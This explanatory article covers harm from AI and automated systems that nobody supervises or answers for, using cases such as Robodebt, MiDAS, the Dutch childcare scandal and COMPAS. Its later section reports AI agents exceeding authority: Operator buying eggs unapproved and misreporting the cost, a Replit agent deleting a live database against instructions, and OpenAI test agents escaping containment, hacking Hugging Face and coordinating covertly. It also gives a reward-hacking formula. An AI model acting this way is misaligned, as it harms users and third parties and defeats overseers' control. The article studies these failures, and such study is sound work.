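# Harm from AI systems that nobody supervises or answers for, and how companies and governments came to recognise it

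## What it means for an AI system to be unsupervised or unaccountable

An AI system is software that produces decisions, predictions, content or actions from data. Government offices use such systems to check benefit claims, banks to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and companies to run parts of their computer networks. Many of these systems learned their behaviour from examples, while others apply rules that a person wrote. The difference matters little to a household that loses money because of a faulty program.

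How much harm a faulty AI system does depends heavily on whether it is supervised and whether anyone is accountable for it. A system is supervised if a person reviews what it does or can stop it in time. An identifiable person or organisation is accountable for it if they must explain what it did, submit to judgement and bear the consequences. Supervision and accountability can fail separately, and a remedy for one may not fix the other, although public debate often groups both under "human oversight" or "human control".

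A hypothetical example helps distinguish unsupervised systems from unaccountable ones. Suppose a benefits office pays 50,000 households a month and buys a program that compares each household's file with income records and stops the payment if the two seem to disagree. The program wrongly stops 2% of payments, so 1,000 households lose income they are entitled to.

The company that built the program is its *provider*, the organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The office is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the European Union's AI Act, under which a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. The stopped payments are an *AI incident*. The paper follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body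 of mostly wealthy democracies, in using this term for an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. If a tester had found the fault before any household lost money, it would have been only a hazard.

### Supervision

The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems grades them by how far they can act without a person. Its four levels come from a scale first drawn up for aviation.

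| Level | What the system can do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | It cannot act on its own output, which a person uses or ignores at will | The program lists doubtful files and a clerk decides what to do about them |
| Human in the loop | It acts if a person agrees | The program proposes a stop, and nothing happens until a clerk approves |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person vetoes the action | The program stops the payment at the end of the day unless a clerk objects |
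| Human out of the loop | It acts without human involvement | The program stops the payment and sends the letter |

A system at the last level is unsupervised by design. One level up, whether anyone supervises the system depends largely on circumstances. In slides that present the framework, the OECD (2022) classes a typical credit-scoring system as "human on-the-loop", which means a bank employee can veto its decisions. A veto is useful only if the person has time to use it. Suppose the benefits program stops 3,000 payments in a day, 1,000 of them wrongly, and a single clerk spends two minutes on each file. The review takes 100 hours, but the deadline passes on the first evening, so the system is unsupervised in practice even though the office officially has a human on the loop. Even a clerk with enough time may accept the program's output without checking it properly, a tendency that psychologists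 call automation bias.

A working review limits the damage from an error. Suppose the office makes payments in ten daily batches of 5,000, and the program wrongly stops about 100 payments in each. A clerk who examines the first batch and has the power to halt the program limits the damage to about 100 households. Without the clerk, the same fault affects all ten batches. A human official who misreads a rule gets only their own files wrong, but a program repeats its mistake in every file of the same kind.

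A second AI system might seem a cheaper reviewer than a clerk. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works out when such a check is worth having, for the case of software in which one model writes code and another looks for flaws. Let *b* be the probability that the first system makes an error on a given case, and *t* the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over all cases, the probability that an error gets through is

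E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the first system are also hard for the checker, which is likely if both learned from the same data. In the benefits office, *b* averages 2%. If the checker misses 10% of errors, independently of where the program goes wrong, errors in 0.2% of payments go undetected, affecting 100 households. But if it misses 10% of the errors that testers plant and 60% of those the program itself makes, 600 households lose their money, six times as many as the test would lead the office to expect. Ghanem hypothesises more broadly that models of common origin fail together when they build, defend and test the same software, but nobody has yet measured this directly. The formula also applies to people, such as a clerk who reads the program's verdict before opening the file and so is no longer an independent check.

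None of this makes an unsupervised system wrong in itself. Ghanem would let some systems run alone, depending on how serious and how reversible their actions are, how fast the task moves, how easily somebody can verify the result, and how exposed the system is to attack. People would still decide what the system should do, answer for it, and be able to halt it as a last resort.

*AI agents* fit the four levels badly. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little or no approval between steps. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes the shift to agents as a move from producing text to taking part in the control of something. An agent told to clear the office's backlog of doubtful claims might look up income records, write to a household, amend its file and close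 the case. If a clerk approved the task but none of the steps, no human was in the loop for the actions that affected the household.

"Unsupervised" here means that an AI system acts without human supervision. The term is unrelated to *unsupervised learning*, a training method in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. The OECD gives the example of a self-driving vehicle, which acts on its surroundings without human supervision but learned to recognise them by supervised learning, from labelled examples.

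### Accountability

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which predates current AI systems and concerns public bodies. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either an official or a whole organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Scholars dispute whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens insists that it should, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely giving out information. The sanction need not be a fine or come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce anything, but parliament can press the minister, who can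 press the office concerned.

Accountability is narrower than transparency. If the benefits office publishes its 2% error rate on a website, it is transparent, but no particular body has to read the figure, and the office faces no consequences if one does. Allmendinger and colleagues make the same point about companies that disclose the risks of their AI systems: disclosure brings accountability only if those who receive it can impose consequences. Accountability is also narrower than control. Orders, budgets and rules direct conduct in advance, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. A clerk's veto is a form of control, but it gives the households no one to complain to.

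The program itself cannot answer for harm either. DeBardeleben observes that after a harmful action engineers can retrain the model, restrict its tools or switch it off, but the model has no career or professional standing to lose, so the people and organisations around it bear the consequences. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, makes harmful actions less likely but does not settle who answers for them.

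In the benefits office, a lack of accountability makes the error last longer. Correcting it might take a month if an ombudsman can demand an explanation and the minister has to act on the finding. Where nobody has to answer for the error, the office and the provider may pass a household's letter back and forth for a year. If payments stay stopped until the office corrects the error, the total months of lost income equal the number of households affected multiplied by the number of months the correction takes.

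| | Accountable: the office corrects the fault after 1 month | Unaccountable: the fault lasts 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: a clerk halts the program after the first batch | 100 households, 100 months of lost income | 100 households, 1,200 months |
| Unsupervised: the program runs through all ten batches | 1,000 households, 1,000 months | 1,000 households, 12,000 months |

The durations are arbitrary, and different ones would change the totals, but multiplying spread by duration is still useful because supervision limits how far an error spreads and accountability limits how long it lasts. With these numbers, a well-supervised program that nobody answers for does slightly more damage than an unsupervised one whose owner must answer for it.

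In real offices, supervision and accountability affect each other. Bovens notes that officials who expect an unfavourable judgement adjust their policies beforehand, so an office that must answer for wrong stops has a reason to employ the clerk. DeBardeleben goes further and argues that an organisation's liability must lead it to set up preventive controls before the system acts; otherwise, liability matters mainly in the inquiry afterwards.

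### Why there may be nobody to answer

Sometimes nobody can take responsibility for what a machine does, even though nobody is evading it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. An operator who follows the manual for a traditional machine can predict what it will do and takes responsibility for the result. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own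 parameters after installation, and no operator gave a wrong command. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases like this, in which nobody had enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it.

More supervision will not always close this gap. Matthias argues that a person cannot supervise a machine that has information the person lacks, or one that handles too many variables too quickly. Supervision can also be too expensive. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. He notes that such machines would be unnecessary if an expert could be present to supervise each one.

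The argument is more convincing for the lift than for the benefits office. If the office's program applies a fixed rule, such as stopping every payment where two registers show different incomes, then somebody wrote the rule and could have foreseen its effect on people with irregular wages. That leaves no gap in responsibility, although those people do not answer for the harm. If the program keeps learning, perhaps nobody can foresee which households it will harm, but the office can know that it will harm about 2% of them. Matthias sets such statistical knowledge aside because it does not guarantee against errors and so does not help decide who is responsible for one. That seems too quick, because an office that expects to stop 1,000 payments wrongly each month can choose to open an appeals desk before it switches the program on.

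Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, though one can exist without the other. On Bovens's account, a forum can hold the organisation itself to account for the outcome without first working out which official met which test of responsibility. An organisation may therefore have to explain itself and pay even where no individual deserves blame.

A more common obstacle is that many people each controlled a small part. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*. Bovens describes how decisions in a large organisation pass through several people, and staff leave before anyone sees the results, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. By the mid-1990s, writers on computer ethics had applied the idea to software, because groups and companies, rather than lone programmers, were already producing most of it.

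In the benefits case, the provider wrote the matching software, the tax authority supplied income records that were a year old, a consultant chose the threshold for stopping payments, a manager signed the contract, and a clerk's name is at the bottom of the letter. People in such a chain may sincerely think that the harm is someone else's responsibility. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers, who often did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as within their power or responsibility to address. In their field, software modules pass through many developers before they become a product.

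Even complete candour might not settle who was responsible. Suppose the old income record and the consultant's threshold would each have stopped a certain payment on its own. The tax authority and the consultant can then each say, correctly, that the household would have lost its money anyway. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to grade responsibility in such cases for groups of AI agents and machines. A contributor's degree of responsibility is one divided by the number of factors that an investigator must change, or hold fixed, to make the harm disappear. Here the investigator must change both, so each party scores one half. The grades measure involvement, not how much each party should pay. They also require a trustworthy record of who did what, and Du and Chen point out that ordinary debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing.

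Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to tell who is responsible. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a body, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for the whole, or each person for their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires the facts that are hard to establish when many people are involved. Holding the organisation to account is the most practical option for a household whose payment has been stopped, but Bovens had a single public body in mind. An AI system usually involves at least two organisations, so the household must still find out whether the provider or the deployer has to answer.

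People who study, build and regulate AI systems disagree about how serious the problem is, and most hold some version of one of four views. Some think the main danger is decisions that nobody answers for, however simple the software that produced them. Others think it is systems, especially AI agents, that exceed the authority people gave them. A third group holds that existing laws and regulators can already deal with the harm, if the regulators use the powers they have. A fourth believes that alarm about AI systems, and the new rules it leads to, do more harm than the systems do.

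## The view that the danger is decisions nobody answers for

The first of these views comes mainly from legal scholars, judges and public inquiries that have examined automated decisions about benefits, criminal charges, jobs and medical care. They blame the institution more than its software. When an office, insurer or police force hands part of a decision to a program, the person affected gets a result without usable reasons and has to prove it wrong. The staff who might once have corrected it can blame the program, and the managers who bought the program can blame the staff. An error then lasts until a court or the press forces somebody to explain it.

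The best-documented case involved arithmetic that a clerk could do on paper.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which could compel evidence, reconstructed how the system worked and who knew what about it.

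The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the annual total their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match, the department sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the annual total, the system divided it evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often a whole year. For any fortnight in which the average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the department claimed an overpayment.

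Suppose a person earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, and spent the year's other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly declaring no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have left A$13,000 undeclared while on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the department would claim back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights. It would claim A$5,850 in all from someone who owed nothing, and could add a 10% penalty of A$585. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Experts had long known how many recipients have uneven earnings, notes Peter Whiteford, the social security researcher whose findings appear in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

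The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Under the earlier practice, as the Royal Commission describes it, a mismatch between the records only started an inquiry. Each year compliance officers read the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt made the tax data sufficient proof unless the recipient could rebut it. The plan was for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with gross savings of A$1.1 billion and as little staff involvement as possible.

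From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, partly because many letters went to old addresses. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The demands went back as far as five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017 the system had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

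Robodebt did not learn from data. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) contrasts it with machine-learning systems and concludes that its simplicity made the harm entirely predictable. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says that it was not technically an AI system but that the lessons may still apply to AI regulation. People who think the danger is decisions nobody answers for count Robodebt as an example because recipients, like people facing a more sophisticated program, got a result without a caseworker or an explanation. Robodebt also did not leave a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, since officials had written advice about the flaw before the first letter went out.

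The Commission's chronology of warnings runs for five years.

| When | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not fit the law | The Department of Human Services keeps averaging in its proposal |
| February 2015 | A briefing tells ministers that the plan would need new legislation | The proposal that goes to Cabinet omits averaging and says no legislation is required |
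| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports false debts and a suicide, and the national welfare council writes to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman investigates | Officials give misleading explanations, and the Ombudsman reports that the debts are accurate |
| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging proves nothing | The department recalculates those debts and goes on averaging |
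| August 2018 | Outside solicitors draft advice that averaging is not permissible | Officials never have the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General confirms that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government stops relying on it alone in November |

Australia therefore had forums of the kind Bovens describes, but the Ombudsman depended on the departments for information. The tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, so a ruling for one person helped nobody else. An appeal could cancel a debt but leave in place the rule that produced it. The decisive pressure came from two Federal Court cases in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling. The second ended in a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt.

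Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. The Commission's totals are slightly lower. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had taken and cancel the rest, and in 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million.

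Documents that the Commission made public then allowed the claimants to reopen the case and allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Most claimants can either take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or have their claim assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Beach expects the last payments by July 2028. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements.

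Far less happened to individuals. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. It referred six people, including Morrison, to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the two officials' key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence. The state has paid, nearly seven years after it stopped the scheme, but the settlement ended the case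 before any court tried the claim that officials knowingly broke the law.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan had made a similar mistake two years earlier. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared records, decided that claimants had committed fraud and imposed penalties. Government Technology reports that the penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, the highest rate in the United States, and that the agency collected them by taking wages and tax refunds. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, some people lost their homes or went bankrupt, and lawyers for the accused found that the state had no evidence for the accusations.

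Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early review of only some of the cases. The State of Michigan's fuller review covered 62,784 cases in which claimants had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85% of those fraud findings. In the other 22,589, the computer flagged possible fraud and passed the file to staff. WKAR (2017) puts total reversals at about 44,000, which implies that the agency also reversed roughly 44% of the findings in which staff had played a part.

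The gap between 85% and 44% fits the argument that unreviewed decisions are worse, but it does not measure how many errors staff caught, because the computer may have sent them a different kind of case. A 44% error rate is also very poor for a process that involves people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in cases involving staff, up to May 2017, to the agency's averaging of quarterly wages. Staff who used the same averages as the program had little chance of spotting its mistake.

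The agency stopped fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to records that Government Technology examined, officials should have known of a fault in the data more than a year earlier. The state refunded US$20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. It also agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action of about 3,000 people. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports the final court approval, which came more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

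In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials penalised people whom software had flagged as suspect. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, describes an anti-fraud policy built on a risk-detection algorithm, under which the tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate frauds. NL Times reported that the algorithm flagged families with dual nationality as high-risk more often than others. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials who reviewed the flagged applications were not told why an applicant had scored highly, so they could not check the reasons for the score.

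The tax authority often demanded that families repay everything they had received, sometimes over a small mistake on a form. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 through penalties. The authorities took two daughters from that family into care. The article also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number at more than 1,600. Neither count shows how many of the children would have stayed at home without the false debts.

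The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised each family at least €30,000, though DutchNews.nl (2021) notes that the prime minister stayed on as caretaker until the March election. A later parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of the state, including the courts, which had offered citizens no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). Redress has been slow, and it was June 2025 before the government recognised the added harm to children it had taken from their parents (Government of the Netherlands, *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care*, 2025).

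### Scores in hospitals, courts and police stations

In health care and criminal justice, a professional usually makes the final decision and the software supplies a score or a match. People who hold this view think that nobody may answer for these decisions either. The professional relies on the score, the software provider says the score is only advice, and the person affected often does not know it exists.

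Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), examined a commercial algorithm that ranked patients for extra care. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large American hospital, including the algorithm's scores and the patients' later health and costs. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically considered them for extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

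The provider had built the program to predict medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need, and it predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients. But American hospitals and insurers spent about US$1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the provider, they found that having the program predict a combination of health and cost cut the bias by 84%.

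The study measured whom the program would select, not what happened to the patients it passed over. Its most useful finding about accountability is that the program did well at the task its makers had set, so a hospital that checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the bias because they had the data to compare patients' scores with how ill they were, and few outsiders can get such data.

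Even full access may not settle whether a system is fair, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. COMPAS is a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and American courts have used it in bail and sentencing. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups, since about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores did reoffend.

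Both sets of figures are correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people labelled risky who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly labels risky. In the Broward data, *p* was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If two groups differ in *p*, a score with the same PPV and FNR for both must have a different FPR for each, unless it wrongly labels nobody risky. Somebody has to decide which kind of error to equalise. When a court buys a finished score, the company that sells it has in effect made that choice, and no judge has to defend it.

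The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on this kind of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the defendant could not see how the company had calculated his score. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS if they received written warnings about its limits and did not base a sentence on it alone. The ruling keeps the judge answerable for the sentence, but the defendant still cannot check a score that may have influenced it.

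Police have made arrests on even thinner grounds. In January 2020 Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours over a theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a poor surveillance image to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs. The contractor had seen only the footage, not the theft, so this apparent second piece of evidence came from the same source as the software's match. In 2024 the city paid US$300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. The real number could be higher, since police do not always disclose that they used the software, and nobody can calculate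 an error rate without knowing how many searches they ran.

The British Post Office scandal shows that criminal courts can also trust ordinary software too much. According to McGuire and Renaud's *Harm, injustice and technology* (2023), hundreds of people who ran local post offices were unjustly prosecuted and convicted, almost entirely on evidence generated by a computer system.

nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, predicts how long patients will need further care after they leave hospital. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two patients who had died alleged that the insurer used these predictions to stop paying for care against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed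 those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal a denial, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. If both figures are right, 1,000 denials lead to about two appeals and two reversals. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be treated as the program's error rate, and nobody can tell how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. An insurer in that position would seldom have to justify a denial, whether or not it was correct. In hiring, *Mobley v. Workday* raises a similar question about job applicants whom screening software rejects.

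### Whether the harm needs automation at all

Critics of this view argue that most of these cases were failures of administration that happened to involve computers. Governments wrongly accused people of fraud long before they had software. The Royal Commission put much of the blame for Robodebt on ministers who wanted savings and officials who concealed legal advice. In the Netherlands, people chose to demand full repayment, and judges upheld that decision. Chouldechova's identity applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe by instinct. The Australian Academy of the Humanities, although critical of Robodebt, accepts that staff following the same procedures could have made the same miscalculations.

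The Academy replies that staff would have made them more slowly, and perhaps in a way more open to challenge. Under the old Australian procedure, an officer opened the file, spoke to the recipient and could ask the employer for pay records. At any of these steps the officer might have learned that the person had worked for only half the year. Robodebt removed all these steps and, as the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) explains, left the people who received the letters to check the calculation themselves. The Royal Commission, in a passage that IDM quotes, called this removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. The Academy adds that an office can use the computer as an excuse, since people tend to regard its output as objective.

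The figures support the reply on scale. Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have taken about 43 years to finish the 866,857 planned reviews, whereas at 20,000 letters a week the reviews would take about 43 weeks. A government could have ordered staff to average incomes by hand, but it could not have reached hundreds of thousands of people in a few years without hiring far more staff, many of whom would have had to listen to people explain why the debt was wrong.

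The reply is weaker on why the scheme lasted so long. Officials had noticed the flaw by 2014, and tribunal members later told the department about it in case after case. More caseworkers would have prevented many false debts, but they could not have forced the department to act on what it already knew. Michigan's figures are another reason for caution about putting staff back into a process. The section "Whether human oversight prevents the harm" covers how well human review works in general. The Commission went beyond human review and asked the government to consider a clear route of appeal, publication of the rules that automated systems follow, and a body with the power to audit those systems. Such an auditor could have compared a few hundred of the pilot debts with payslips in 2015, before the department began sending 20,000 letters a week.

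## The view that the danger is systems that exceed their authority

Robodebt and MiDAS did what officials had set them up to do. Many AI safety researchers, some government institutes and the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) worry more about systems that do something nobody asked for. They expect a capable system to pursue its goal by means its owners never authorised, and to finish before anyone can step in. Most of their evidence comes from software, computer networks and online services, where an AI agent can do a lot of damage just by issuing commands.

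### From Wiener to AI agents

The argument is much older than AI agents. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author at draughts. Wiener accepted that people could in principle work out what such a machine was doing, but thought they might be too late. He therefore argued that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time must be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He compared the danger to the story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

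Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. Wiener's argument still applies to a machine without a will, because it depends only on people choosing a purpose badly and having too little time to correct it.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned this worry into a list of research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their running example is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for carrying a box across a room, it may knock over a vase because breaking it doesn't affect the reward. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may learn to shut off its vision. Researchers call the second failure *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The paper adds that people cannot check everything a robot does, so its training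 has to rely on quicker, less complete checks.

A simplified model shows why reward hacking is likeliest on tasks that are too hard. Suppose an agent earns one point if its result passes an automatic check. Honest work passes with probability *p* and a shortcut passes with probability *q*. If somebody catches the shortcut with probability *d* and deducts *c* points, training favours the shortcut whenever

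*q* − *dc* > *p*.

On an impossible task, honest work has no chance of passing. If nobody is looking, a shortcut also has no chance of being caught, so a system does better by taking any shortcut that might pass than by working honestly.

Alan Chan and colleagues extended the argument to agents in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They describe a system as more agentic if it can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world without a person in between, acts as if it were pursuing an objective, and plans over a long period. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not make the people who build and use it less responsible.

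A minor case from early 2025 illustrates how an AI system can exceed its authority. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) describes a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the nearby shop with the cheapest eggs. Operator reportedly bought a dozen, for a total of $31, and then misreported the cost. The user had not said where the task ended, and the agent was able to pay. The purchase in a way served the user's goal, since people who look for cheap eggs usually want to buy some. But OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for confirmation, and it made the purchase without approval.

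A system is more likely to exceed its authority during a longer task. If each step carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an unauthorised action, a task of 100 steps has about a 1% chance of including one, and a task of 10,000 steps has about a 63% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent of each other. Having a person approve every step also takes more work as tasks get longer, so people are least likely to supervise the longest tasks closely.

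### A deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs software for its customers. By his account, the agent deleted his live database on the ninth day. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. He discovered the loss himself while working with it. The agent wrote that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it using Replit's rollback function.

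Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. The cause of the deletion is not entirely clear. Many reports repeated the agent's message that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text and may have little to do with what went wrong.

The case is good evidence about permissions, because Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction in a conversation and the software did not enforce it. The case is weaker evidence that agents break rules to reach their goals, since deleting the database did not help complete the application.

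### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 fit the argument much better. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must retrieve a secret string from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

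In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the programs that process customers' datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold in one program to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average.

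Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of its AI-based monitoring, and shut the agents out on 13 July. It reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents they were. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run.

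OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about other activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own network. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems, the staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI made the connection public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

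Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models write out as they work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests found an improvised message board on a service they shared. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

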